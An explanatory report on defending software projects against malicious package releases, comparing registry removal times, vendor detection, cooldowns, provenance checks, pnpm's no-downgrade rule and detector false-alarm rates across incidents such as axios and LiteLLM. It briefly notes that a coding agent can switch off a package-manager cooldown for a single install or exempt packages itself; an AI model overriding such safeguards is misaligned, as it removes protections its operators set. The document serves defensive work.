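| Removal | 03:15, 2 hours 54 minutes later | Quarantine 2 hours 32 minutes after upload |

LiteLLM says its malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and received the first report only after 79 minutes.

In both attacks, a large part of the delay came after someone had reported the malicious release. Users reported the axios compromise on GitHub at about 01:00, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. Another member of the axios project contacted npm at 01:38, and npm removed the malicious versions 97 minutes later. PyPI took 72 minutes to act on the first LiteLLM report and 117 minutes to act on telnyx, another Python package compromised in the same wave, although reports from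 trusted researchers can trigger an automatic quarantine on PyPI. A firewall can block a malicious release during this time if its seller identifies it before the registry acts.

### What the sellers claim

Socket says that its automated detection flagged the malicious `plain-crypto-js` at 00:05:41, about six and a half minutes after the upload. That was 15 minutes before axios 1.14.1 came out. A firewall that checked transitive dependencies and blocked flagged packages could have stopped every install of the malicious axios versions. But Socket's free firewall only warns until a person confirms the flag, so its users' protection would have depended on how soon someone did.

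Sonatype says it flagged the malicious axios versions "within minutes", at 01:04. This is true of 0.30.4, which came out at about 01:00, but 1.14.1 had already been available for 43 minutes.

Both figures come from the sellers themselves. Sellers also choose which incidents to write about, and a company that was slow to notice an attack has little reason to publish how long it took.

The free public feed was much slower. OSV's record for axios is timestamped 03:15:49, the same minute npm removed the malicious versions. The record comes from GitHub, which owns npm and may have published the advisory as part of the removal. Tools may have received it even later, because OSV's dates don't show when a record became available to query. For `smart-npv-mcp`, the gap was two days.

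A firewall that relied only on this record would therefore have blocked almost nothing during the attack. The record was more useful afterwards, because the malicious versions could remain in caches and on mirror servers.

### How much a block can stop

A simple formula shows how these delays affect protection. Suppose that people install a malicious release at a constant rate until the registry removes it after *T* minutes. The seller needs *d* minutes to reach a verdict, and the verdict needs *p* minutes to reach the user's firewall. Installs in the first *d* + *p* minutes get through, and the firewall stops the rest:

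share stopped = 1 − (*d* + *p*) / *T*

If the verdict arrives only after the removal, the share is zero.

If a release stays available for 180 minutes, close to the axios figure, and *d* + *p* is 12 minutes, the firewall stops 1 − 12/180, or about 93%. The 12 minutes are an assumption, since no independent source has measured this delay.

The other 7% can still be a lot of installs. If everyone behind LiteLLM's 119,000 malicious downloads had used this firewall, it would still have let about 7,900 through. Using PyPI's exact figure of 152 minutes for *T* raises the estimate to about 9,400, because the same downloads took place in a shorter time.

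The share stopped can be misleading because the number of malicious installs that get through is the install rate multiplied by *d* + *p*, which doesn't depend on removal time. LiteLLM averaged nearly 800 malicious downloads a minute, so each minute of delay let through about that many more. If the registry were slower to remove the package, a firewall would stop a larger share, but its users would be no safer.

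The next table applies the formula to the recorded times with *p* = 0, as if each verdict had reached every firewall immediately, so real results would be worse.

| Source of the verdict | Delay after the release | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| axios 1.14.1: Socket's flag on the dependency | None, the flag came first | 100%, if the flag blocked installs |
| axios 1.14.1: first outside detections | 39 minutes | 78% |
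| axios 1.14.1: Sonatype's flag | 43 minutes | 75% |
| LiteLLM: first report to PyPI | 79 minutes | 48% |
| axios 1.14.1: OSV's record | 174 minutes or more | 0% |

The time a verdict takes to reach the user, *p*, depends on the firewall's design. It is close to zero for Socket's local proxy, which looks up each download online. Semgrep imports OSV data only every two hours, so when it has no verdict of its own, a new OSV record takes an hour on average to reach it. That delay alone would limit Semgrep to stopping about two thirds of installs over a three-hour attack.

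Real install rates vary. If installs pick up during an attack, for example because offices open, a smaller share of them falls in the unprotected first minutes, and the firewall stops more than the formula predicts. If update tools fetch the release as soon as it appears, the firewall stops less. The number of downloads also differs from the number of infected computers, because a build server may download the same file many times a day and some malware runs only on import.

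### How a cooldown works

A cooldown is a rule that refuses any release younger than a set age, whether or not anyone has identified it as malicious. The registry records when each version came out, so the package manager can skip versions that are too new and install the newest remaining one that the manifest allows. If the registry removes a malicious release before the cooldown ends, the user never installs it. If removal takes longer, the malware lists have had the whole cooldown to add the release.

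The registries removed the malicious axios and LiteLLM versions within three hours, so a one-day cooldown would have kept out both.

Package managers added cooldowns in 2025 and 2026, mostly in response to such attacks. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when Renovate, a tool that proposes dependency updates, introduced a waiting period. It was meant to keep projects from breaking when a publisher withdrew an npm package they had already adopted, which publishers can do within 72 hours of its release.

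Package managers use different names and units for the minimum release age setting. The details for npm, pnpm and Yarn come mainly from mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, and those for Python come mainly from PyPI.

| Tool | Setting | Unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | Minutes | One day by default since version 11 |
| npm | `min-release-age` | Days | Available since version 11.10, off by default |
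| Yarn | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | Minutes | Available since version 4.10 |
| uv | `exclude-newer` | A period, such as three days | Optional |
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to` | A date; PyPI announced periods for version 26.1 | Optional |

The units for the waiting period are easy to confuse because npm uses days and pnpm uses minutes. A developer who enters 7 gets a week's wait in npm but only seven minutes in pnpm. A seven-minute wait would have let in the malicious axios release for more than two and a half hours.

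pnpm's default also protects less than it seems to. Robert writes that pnpm 11 installs no version published less than 24 hours ago. But the default is loose, according to Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*: if no version that fits the request is old enough, pnpm installs a newer one anyway. This would include a look-alike or hallucinated package that an attacker registered an hour ago, since all its versions are new. It would also include a new release that an agent requests by its exact number.

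Developers can close this gap by setting the cooldown themselves, even to the same one day. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm never installs a release younger than a cooldown the user has set. It also rechecks the lockfile at each install and stops if a version there is too new, unless the user has turned this check off. If an agent adds an hour-old release on a machine without a cooldown, a build server that has one can still reject it.

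npm's cooldown can confuse an agent. When npm finds no version that is old enough, it reports that there is no matching version before a certain date. It then adds that in most cases the user has requested a version that does not exist, as JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* shows. JFrog sells private registries. An agent could take this to mean that the package name is wrong and look for another package, when it only needed to wait or choose an older version.

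An agent can also switch the cooldown off for a single install, because an option in the npm command overrides npm's configuration file. pip and uv allow a similar exception. A cooldown on a company mirror or in a firewall is harder to bypass.

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, also has a cooldown, but it only delays the pull requests that Dependabot opens. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced in July that Dependabot would wait three days by default. This does not affect an agent that runs `npm install` itself, so a project needs a cooldown in the package manager as well.

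### Would waiting have stopped past attacks?

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers published malware with a maintainer's stolen password or access token. Ten were on npm and two on PyPI, with 41 malicious releases of 15 packages in total. The study compares the time each release stayed online against cooldowns of different lengths.

The malicious releases were available for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41. The other five were releases of two npm packages, eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core, and pnpm's separate rule on publisher evidence would have flagged all of them. A seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40, and the removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

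No release with a known removal time stayed available for more than two and a half days. On this evidence, Dependabot's three-day wait would work as well as a seven-day wait.

Seventeen of the removal times are exact and 20 are upper bounds, so the registry may have removed those 20 releases earlier. This could make cooldowns look slightly worse than they are. A more important limitation is that all 12 attacks were public and well documented. Attacks on popular packages become known quickly because many people and companies watch those packages.

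Santos-Grueiro also collected a broader sample of 4,229 malicious versions of 1,654 existing npm packages, listed in GitHub's advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. Their removal times are unknown, so the study instead uses the time until GitHub published an advisory.

| Cooldown | Reconstructed releases kept out | Wider sample: advisory published in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 of 41 | 76% |
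| 7 days | 40 of 41 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 of 41 | 90% |
| 365 days | 40 of 41 | More than 99% |

In the wider sample, about a quarter of the malicious versions had no advisory after a day, and one in six had none after a week. Some of these had probably already been removed from the registry, because advisories often follow removal. Even so, a buyer should not expect a cooldown to work as well against an attack on an obscure package as it would have against the attack on axios. Longer waits also bring diminishing gains. The share of malicious versions with an advisory rises by seven percentage points between day one and day seven, and by another seven over the next 23 days.

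In *The case for a cooldown*, GitHub gives a similar reason for choosing three days. It cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks from 2018 to 2026 and says a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. For example, in the September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, the malicious versions were available for roughly two hours. Together, those packages had more than 2 billion weekly downloads.

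### How many projects use a cooldown

Tanaka and colleagues looked for cooldowns in popular GitHub projects that use Dependabot. They started with the 10,000 most-starred projects and kept 1,462 with recent activity and a working Dependabot configuration. Between July 2025, when GitHub introduced the cooldown feature, and the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) used it. The largest monthly increases came in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios attack, though the study cannot show that the attack caused them.

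Projects mostly chose simple cooldown settings. Tanaka and colleagues counted a project's setting separately for each type of package it used, such as npm or Python. Of the 244 cooldowns with a general waiting period, 157 (64.3%) were seven days, and the rest ranged from two to 42 days. Fewer than 10% set different periods for major and minor updates.

Developers gave reasons in 92 cases and cited security in 83 of them. In 43 of those 83 cases, they were responding to a warning from a security checker such as zizmor, which looks for unsafe settings in automated builds. This suggests that warnings in tools developers already use can spread cooldowns faster than advice can.

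No project permanently removed the cooldown during the study. Homebrew, which makes a package manager for macOS, removed it from three of its projects while investigating why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests, and later restored it. However, the projects that adopted the cooldown may be unusually committed. They had a median of 360 contributors, compared with 179 in the other projects, and were more likely to publish a security policy.

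These figures predate Dependabot's three-day default of July 2026. Every project that uses Dependabot for ordinary updates now waits unless it opts out, so the useful figure would be how many opt out. Tanaka and colleagues' study measures neither this nor cooldowns in npm or pnpm, which matter more for agents.

### Security fixes that arrive late

A cooldown also delays useful releases. When a maintainer fixes a serious vulnerability, a project that waits a week stays exposed for that week, and the published fix may show attackers where the flaw is.

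Dependabot and Renovate avoid most of this problem by exempting security updates from the cooldown by default. Such an exemption is reasonably safe if it depends on a published advisory about the old version. If it depended on the release notes, an attacker could get malware exempted by describing it as a security fix.

Package managers leave more of the work to the developer. PyPI recommends combining the cooldown with a vulnerability scanner and manually lifting it for a particular fix. npm lets developers list packages to exclude from the waiting period. Tanaka and colleagues found five projects that excluded some packages from Dependabot's cooldown. The projects' reasons included the need for quick fixes to security-critical libraries, such as cryptographic ones, and the lower risk of packages from their own organisation.

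A permanent exclusion lets an attacker who takes over the excluded package reach the project immediately. An exception for one exact version is safer. An agent should not be able to grant either one itself, just as it should not be able to override a block on a package.

A three-day wait is also short compared with how long projects usually take to adopt a fix. Earlier studies that Tanaka and colleagues cite found that many developers do not know about security advisories or are reluctant to act on them, and that npm fixes are slow to reach the projects that need them. Most of the vulnerable versions that Singla and colleagues saw agents choose already had a fix, and a three-day wait would not block any fix older than three days.

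### Who finds the malware if everybody waits?

If every user waited a week before installing a new release, nobody would run a malicious one during that week or notice anything strange, so the cooldown might only postpone the attack.

The axios attack suggests that this worry is exaggerated. Socket flagged `plain-crypto-js` before the first malicious axios version existed, so the detection cannot have depended on victims of that version. Security companies can download and scan a release as soon as it is public, without using it in a real project. Maintainers can also notice a release they didn't make.

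The LiteLLM attack better supports the objection. PyPI received 13 reports from worried users, which it says sped up its response. The first arrived after 79 minutes. Some of those users may have found the malware only because they had installed it. If everyone used cooldowns, such reports would come later or not at all, and detection would depend more on scanners.

Malware that scanners miss is therefore the difficult case. If nobody identifies it before the cooldown ends, users who waited three days install it on the fourth, and their warnings come three days later than they would have without the cooldown. Santos-Grueiro's data record when registries removed each release but not who noticed it first, so they cannot show how much detection depends on people who install early.

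For now, enough people still install new releases early that a single project can start waiting without losing any of the warnings others produce. Most of the popular projects in Tanaka and colleagues' study had no cooldown in April 2026, npm's cooldown is off by default, and projects that do wait choose different periods.

### Malware that stays hidden for months or years

A cooldown does not protect users from malware that goes undetected for longer than the cooldown lasts. One package on PyPI stole AWS credentials from 2021 until 2024. Even a month-long cooldown would have blocked it for only the first month and then let users install it for about three years. Malware lists would not have helped during that time either, because nobody had reported the package. In the formula, *d* was about as long as *T*, so a block would have stopped almost nothing.

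A cooldown's effectiveness depends on how soon somebody notices the malware, however the attacker published it. GitHub says its cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system, but this is too pessimistic about build systems. PyPI traces the March attack on LiteLLM to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline, and a one-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious versions.

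Attackers could also adapt by publishing malware that waits a week before acting, so that it looks harmless while scanners test it and users wait. A scanner that reads the code might still find it. Publishing a clean version first, as the attackers did with `plain-crypto-js`, is a simpler trick that works better against checks on a package's age than against a cooldown. If they had published the clean version 30 days early, the package would have passed the age check in Bagmar and Saraf's hook, but a cooldown would still have refused the new malicious version.

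### When another rule demands the newest release

Some tools instead push agents toward the newest releases. Sharma and colleagues' YUL hook, for example, rejects a manifest that excludes the newest release, even if the cooldown forbids that release.

The two rules clash only when the manifest gives an exact version. If the manifest allows a range that includes the newest release, YUL accepts the file, and a package manager with a cooldown installs the newest version in that range that is old enough and records it in the lockfile. Developers who use both tools should therefore let agents write ranges where the package manager supports them.

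When a file needs an exact version, the hook should request the newest release that has passed the cooldown, using the publication dates the registry already supplies. An exception could allow a newer version when an advisory shows that it fixes a flaw in the version the project uses.

If nobody can change the hook, the cooldown should normally take precedence, because an agent that installs an hour-old version may run malware that no list yet contains. Waiting a few days mostly means missing recent features, and hardly anyone at Endor Labs had asked for the newest version.

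## What do publisher records and popularity add?

A cooldown uses only a release's age. Tools can also use other reputation signals to judge a release that nobody has examined yet. These include the package's download count, the publishing account's history, whether the package's name resembles a popular one, a link to a source repository, and provenance, a signed record of the build workflow that produced the release.

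These signals work best against packages that an attacker creates from scratch. An attacker who hijacks a respected package gets its reputation as well.

| Signal | Attacks it can reveal | Attacks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download count | New look-alikes, registered hallucinated names, public copies of private names | Hijacked popular packages |
| Publisher's history | The same, if the account is new | Releases from a stolen account |
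| Similar name | Look-alikes | Hijacked releases, and invented names that resemble no popular one |
| Link to a source repository | Packages whose files differ from the repository | Malware that the attacker put in the repository |
| Provenance | Releases uploaded with a stolen password or token, if the package normally has provenance | Releases from a hijacked build workflow |

### Popularity, publishers and names

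Newly registered malicious packages rarely have many users. Boychenko (2025), in *North Korea's Contagious Interview Campaign Escalates*, counted 338 malicious npm packages with about 50,000 downloads in total, an average of roughly 150 each. Boychenko works for Socket, which sells package security tools.

Hijacked packages, by contrast, can already be popular. In August 2026 an attacker hijacked the GitHub account that controls keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads, and published malware as new versions, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. In June an attacker published malicious versions of 32 genuine Red Hat packages in 72 seconds. No minimum download count would have stopped either attack. Popularity also attracts attackers. A single social-engineering campaign targeted several maintainers of widely used packages, according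 to the blog Adventures in Nodeland.

A low download count is also weak evidence that a package is malicious. In Santos-Grueiro's random sample of 997 npm packages from the 10,000 most recently updated, 28.4% had no downloads in the past month. Nor do downloads prove that anyone chose the package with care. The empty package react-codeshift got some of its downloads from agents that were apparently following a model's mistake.

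A publisher's history helps identify malicious packages when an attacker uses new accounts. SafeDep, a security company, linked more than 96 packages to 34 throwaway accounts on npm and PyPI. The package names suggest they imitated the internal packages of over 20 organisations. SafeDep thinks a security researcher may have been testing those organisations. The packages still sent the user's name and computer name to an outsider, so blocking them would have been right whatever the intent.

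The same history does not help when an attacker steals an established account. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that flags a release from an account that has never published that package before. The rule missed all 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher the study could identify or infer, because each came from an account that had published the package before.

The axios attacker changed the account's e-mail address, so a rule that also compared addresses would have flagged both malicious axios versions. That rule would also have raised 17 other alerts across the study's samples, and the next attacker can avoid it by leaving the address unchanged. Since June 2026, npm has blocked high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after a change of e-mail address or the use of a recovery code, according to GitHub. This protects everyone who uses those accounts' packages, including people without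 a firewall.

Checking for similar names catches look-alikes but is less useful against hallucinated names. Bagmar and Saraf's hook would presumably have allowed react-codeshift, which differs by several letters from both real names it blends.

### A link that anyone can write

In Santos-Grueiro's first three samples, 86% of npm packages and 87% of PyPI packages linked to a source repository, so a missing link is a reason for suspicion, though a weak one. A link alone is no reason for trust, because the publisher writes it and a look-alike package can point to the genuine project's repository.

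Comparing the package's files with the repository is more useful. An attacker who uploads a release with a stolen token can leave the repository unchanged, so the malware may appear only in the package. However, legitimate packages often contain files generated during the build, which also differ from the source.

Provenance makes the link harder to fake, because the build service records which repository the release came from. On npm it usually comes with trusted publishing, which works as follows, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026):

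1. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token.
3. npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings and exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

npm then adds provenance automatically, as GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains. The maintainer no longer needs a long-lived token that a thief could steal. Someone who does steal a password or token can still upload a release by hand, but it will normally lack the provenance of the project's own workflow.

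A tool can't refuse every package that lacks provenance, because many regularly released npm packages don't have it. Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a more random selection. Missing provenance is more suspicious when the package used to have it.

### pnpm's rule against weaker evidence

pnpm turned this idea into an optional rule, called `no-downgrade`, in November 2025. The original rule sorts releases into three ranks. The highest is for releases from a trusted publisher, the next for releases with provenance alone, and the lowest for releases with neither.

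pnpm compares each version with everything the package published before it, in order of date. If the version ranks lower than the best earlier release, pnpm refuses it. The version number makes no difference, except that pnpm doesn't compare stable versions with earlier prereleases.

For example, earlier releases of the package undici-types had provenance, but version 6.19.3 came out without it in July 2024. pnpm blocks that version and every later one without provenance, including 7.0.0. It allows 7.1.0 because that version has provenance again. The same npm account published the package before and after the change, so a check on the publisher would have found nothing unusual.

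Later versions of pnpm changed the ranking. Since version 11.4.0, pnpm counts a trusted publisher only if the release also has provenance. Version 11.5.0 added a higher rank for staged releases, which a maintainer approves with a second login factor. After a package publishes one staged release, pnpm checks that all later releases are staged too, including ordinary releases from the project's own workflow.

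### One security fix behind most of the failures

In September 2026, Santos-Grueiro measured how much the rule disrupts installs by resolving the latest versions of two groups of npm packages with pnpm 10.29.3. The rule blocked 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages (1.6%) and 76 of the 997 recently updated ones (7.6%). It blocked 9.2% of a second sample of recently updated packages a week later.

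In 15 of the 16 failures among popular packages and 68 of the 76 others, pnpm refused a dependency rather than the requested package. All 16 popular packages were JavaScript tools for building, checking or testing code, which agents use often.

One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. semver is a library for comparing version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023 its maintainers fixed a vulnerability in version 7.5.2 and published it with provenance. A month later, a maintainer copied the fix to the older 6.x versions by hand, without provenance, so pnpm blocks the security fix as a "possible package takeover". No newer 6.x release exists, so the same failure affects every package that needs semver 6.

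Ten backports, which are fixes copied to an older major version, caused 53 of the 92 failures in the two groups. Three of the ten fixed published vulnerabilities. In April 2026, maintainers of uuid, a library that generates identifiers, fixed a flaw in three older versions on the same day. They published one by hand and two through the trusted publisher, and pnpm blocked only the one published by hand. Five days later they released it again through the trusted publisher, and pnpm accepted it.

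Maintainers now have less reason to publish backports by hand. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced in September that a package can have several trusted workflows, so a project could set one up for its older versions.

### Which attacks the rule can flag

The rule works only when a package has an earlier release with stronger evidence to compare against. In Santos-Grueiro's collection of npm malware advisories, only 289 of 1,654 attacked packages (17.5%) had such a release. Two large campaigns account for about half of those 289, so the interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%. Without these campaigns, the share is 9.3%.

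The rule would have flagged at most 507 of the 4,229 malicious versions (12.0%). The true number could be lower because npm had deleted the versions and Santos-Grueiro assumed they had no provenance.

The results are similar for the 12 reconstructed attacks with stolen credentials. The rule flags 17 of the 41 malicious releases, and all 17 are in packages that had previously published with provenance or an equivalent record. It flags nothing in the attacks on chalk and debug or the March attack on LiteLLM, whose packages had no such history.

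With the access they had, attackers could also have avoided the flags on 15 of the 17 releases by adding the missing evidence. In 13 cases, the earlier releases had only provenance, and the rule doesn't check which repository the provenance names, so a build in the attacker's own repository would have been enough. The other two were the axios releases, where the attacker controlled the maintainer's npm account and could have registered a different trusted publisher.

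The rule therefore catches attackers who don't try to imitate the project's normal releases. It is still useful while most projects don't use it, because few attackers have a reason to prepare for it. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that enable the rule. If it became a default, attackers would probably adapt.

The rule's benefit also overlaps with that of a cooldown. With a strict one-day wait already in place, the rule would add protection only against the five releases that outlasted, or may have outlasted, the wait. Together the two would have stopped all 41, provided the attackers had added no evidence.

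### Fewer blocks without losing the attacks

Some users asked pnpm to compare releases only within the same major version, which would let semver 6.3.1 through. A pnpm maintainer objected that someone with stolen credentials can publish on any version line, and the axios attack supports the objection. Axios's maintainers had published 0.30.3 by hand without provenance, and the attacker then published 0.30.4 from the same account, also without provenance. The registry's records for the two releases differ only in the account's e-mail address, so the looser rule would accept both.

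Limiting the rule to recent releases works better. pnpm has an age cutoff that exempts releases older than a chosen number of days. Santos-Grueiro tested several on the same packages:

| Age cutoff | Popular packages blocked | Recently updated packages blocked | Flagged malicious releases still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 1,000 | 77 of 997 | 17 of 17 |
| 7 days | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| 30 days | 0 | 19 | 16 |
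| 365 days | 0 | 35 | 16 |

The popular failures disappear because every release behind them was more than 600 days old. The one malicious release missing from the last column has no known removal time. Thirty days seems sensible because it leaves a margin for malware that takes weeks to find. The cutoff must also be longer than the project's cooldown. It wasn't in 157 of 588 repositories that set both, so pnpm checked only packages that the cooldown exempted.

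### Malware with valid provenance

On 14 July 2026 an attacker published malware in four packages of AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing message-based software. The packages together had over 3 million weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026). Microsoft (2026) counted five malicious versions, published within about 90 minutes.

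According to AsyncAPI's report, one of the project's automated workflows ran code from outsiders while it had access to secrets. A fix was waiting for approval when the attacker used this flaw to steal the login of the project's release bot. The attacker then pushed malicious code to the branches from which the project publishes. The project's normal workflow built the code and published it through npm's trusted publisher, so the attacker didn't need an npm password.

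All five versions had valid and accurate provenance, because the project's real workflow had built them from its real repository. AsyncAPI says that trusted publishing validates where a request comes from, not "the integrity of the underlying code changes". StepSecurity (2026) likewise concludes that provenance offers no protection once an attacker has a login that can change the code. pnpm's rule would not have blocked the releases either.

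The malicious AsyncAPI versions were each available on npm for at most about four hours and eight minutes. By AsyncAPI's timeline, the first was published at 07:10 UTC and npm had removed all five by 11:18. AsyncAPI reports four hours and 20 minutes because it counts from when the attacker pushed the code. A one-day cooldown would have blocked all five versions. npm 12's block on install scripts would not have helped, because the malware ran when a program imported the package.

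Such attacks are no longer rare, with publicly reported cases at least once a month from June to October 2026. They affected Red Hat, AsyncAPI, keyv, a small package called dforge-mcp, and LiteLLM. The malicious dforge-mcp release was the newest version for only about 36 minutes in September. Eleven days later, neither OSV nor GitHub's database had an advisory for it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. In Santos-Grueiro's collection, 119 malicious versions of 46 packages came through the projects' own trusted publishers, and pnpm's rule flags none of them.

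Checking the details of a package's provenance can sometimes reveal an attack that checking only for its presence would miss. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) points out that the provenance in the Red Hat attack listed a temporary branch the attacker had created, but nobody checked it. A tool could raise an alert whenever the repository, workflow or branch changes.

Such alerts can be frequent. Santos-Grueiro tested 165 packages with at least two signed releases. A rule that compared the full identity in the signature raised at least one alert on 75.8% of them, largely because many projects publish each release under a new tag, a label for one version of the code. Ignoring both tags and branches reduced this to 13.9%, but would have missed the unusual branch in the Red Hat attack. Accepting any tag while still comparing branches gave 30.3%, which is a reasonable compromise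 if a person reviews the alerts but too many for automatic refusals.

### A trusted name with a new owner

In October 2026 the company Bloom Security described a way to publish someone else's npm package without stealing anything. npm identified a trusted repository by its name, such as `owner/project`, rather than by the permanent number GitHub gives each repository. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, somebody else could claim the old name and publish the package from there.

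The flaw applied only if the named repository had never published the package, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million downloads a month, averaging only several hundred each. The count excludes names that GitHub had already withdrawn from reuse. Bloom proved the method on its own package, and it is unknown whether any attacker used it.

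A release published this way would have had valid provenance that named the attacker's repository. Maintainers of many of the exposed packages had presumably published their earlier versions by hand, so the attacker's release would have had the highest rank. For those packages, while that release remained on npm, pnpm's rule would have refused a clean release that the real maintainer uploaded by hand.

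Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes a release first, and the first release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement doesn't make clear whether it did the same for settings used to publish before the change. Bloom says npm's trusted publishing from GitLab, another code host, has the same weakness.

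Bloom has not named the exposed packages, so Help Net Security suggests that users check whether the provenance names the repository the project should come from. This works if the project has moved and the user knows its new address. If the package's page still links to the old address, the check passes because the names match. A firewall should therefore compare the permanent number rather than the name.

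Bloom also says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). But an exposed package is not necessarily malicious, and Bloom has no evidence that anyone had hijacked this one.

### Refuse or ask?

A reputation signal should lead to an automatic refusal only when refusing a package by mistake does little harm. For example, if an agent requests a little-used package whose name is one letter away from a popular one, the firewall can refuse it and suggest the popular one. The agent usually wanted the popular one, and a person can approve the rare exception.

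Weaker publication evidence is often only the result of a backport, so it is a poorer reason to refuse an install outright. Santos-Grueiro recommends treating such alerts as prompts for review. When the manifest allows a range of versions, the package manager can install the newest one that passes without asking anyone. pnpm has done this since versions 11.28 and 12.7. A person needs to decide only when the manifest requires an exact version that fails or when no version in the range passes, and an unattended agent should wait for that decision.

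The person needs more than the alert to decide. For uuid 13.0.1, it would have helped to know that the project had published the same fix for two other versions through its trusted publisher that day. Any approval should cover only the exact version. Santos-Grueiro found 290 repositories that exempt whole packages from pnpm's rule. Exempting all of axios to allow version 0.30.3 would also have allowed the attacker's 0.30.4.

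A package's good reputation should never be a reason to skip another check. A firewall that skipped its malware list or cooldown for packages with 100 million weekly downloads and valid provenance would have let through the malicious versions of keyv.

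## How often is a harmless package blocked?

A blocking tool will sometimes refuse a harmless package, for one of two reasons. A feed of confirmed malware may list the package by mistake, and every tool that relies on the feed then blocks it. Or a detector or rule may block the package on suspicion, before anyone has confirmed that it is malicious. Mistakes in feeds should be rare, because a listing is supposed to follow a review. Blocking on suspicion is less reliable. For example, pnpm's rule on publisher evidence blocked 1.6% of popular packages, and Bagmar and Saraf's name and server checks flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded.

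### Why most alarms are false

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless packages that it flags. Whether a rate of 1% is good depends on the base rate, the share of all packages that are malicious. If malware is rare, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can flag more harmless packages than malicious ones.

For *One Detector Fits All* (2025), Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues collected 91,949 releases uploaded to PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025, of which 216, or about one in 426, were malicious. The count comes from public malware lists and the researchers' own checks, so it leaves out malware that nobody noticed.

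The detector gives each release a score, and the user sets the score that triggers an alarm. At the strict setting meant for PyPI's staff, it found 92 of the 216 malicious releases, an average of 2.48 a day.

PyPI received about 2,485 of these releases a day, nearly all of them harmless. A detector with a false-positive rate of *r* therefore raises about 2,485 × *r* false alarms a day. If it still finds 2.48 malicious releases a day, then:

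share of alarms that are real = 2.48 / (2.48 + 2,485 × *r*)

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Real share, with finds held at 2.48 a day | Real share measured in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 2.5 | 50% | 53% |
| 1% | About 25 | 9% | 19% |
| 10% | About 250 | 1% | 2% |

The measured shares are higher mainly because a looser setting also finds more malware, with 180 malicious releases caught at the 1% setting and 196 at the 10% setting. Finding more malware can't solve the problem, because even if a detector caught all 216 malicious releases with a false-positive rate of 1%, about four in five of its alarms would still be false.

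Loosening the setting also has diminishing returns. Loosening it from 0.1% to 1% caught 88 more malicious releases and raised 700 more false alarms, about eight for each additional release caught. Loosening it from 1% to 10% caught only 16 more and raised 8,371 more false alarms, over 500 for each.

The base rate also explains why detectors look so precise in tests. GuardDog had a precision of 97% in the npm comparison by Guo and colleagues, where nearly half the packages were malicious. This implies that it wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate it would raise about 60 false alarms a day on PyPI's releases, compared with at most six real finds. This estimate is probably too high, because the comparison tested popular packages, which set off more false alarms than random ones.

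### The same detector for a registry and a company

PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. According to Dark Reading, the scanner flagged a third of popular packages. In interviews cited by Montaruli and colleagues, PyPI's maintainers said they could spend about 20 minutes a week reviewing alarms, and that each alarm took roughly a minute.

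Montaruli and colleagues argue that their strict setting fits this budget, because it raised 2.18 false alarms a day, which would take about 15 minutes a week to review. But reviewers don't know in advance which alarms are false, so they would have to read all of the roughly 33 raised each week, which would take more than half an hour. The setting comes close to what PyPI's staff could manage, but it misses more than half the known malware.

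The second test used a list of 584 Python packages from a multinational software company. These packages had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days, about 43 a day. Montaruli and colleagues chose the 10% setting, which had caught 91% of the malware among all the PyPI releases. It raised 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day, which a security engineer could review in a few minutes. The 30% setting raised only 3.5 a day.

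The company can accept a 10% rate because it checks less than 2% as many releases as the registry does and because a missed attack would hit its own products. No attack affected any of its packages during the test, so the test measured how much work the detector causes but not how much malware it would catch.

The detector flagged only 2.9% of the company's releases, well below the 10% the setting allows. One likely reason is that companies tend to use established packages, and Montaruli and colleagues trained the detector partly on highly ranked ones. It might flag more releases for an agent that picks unfamiliar packages.

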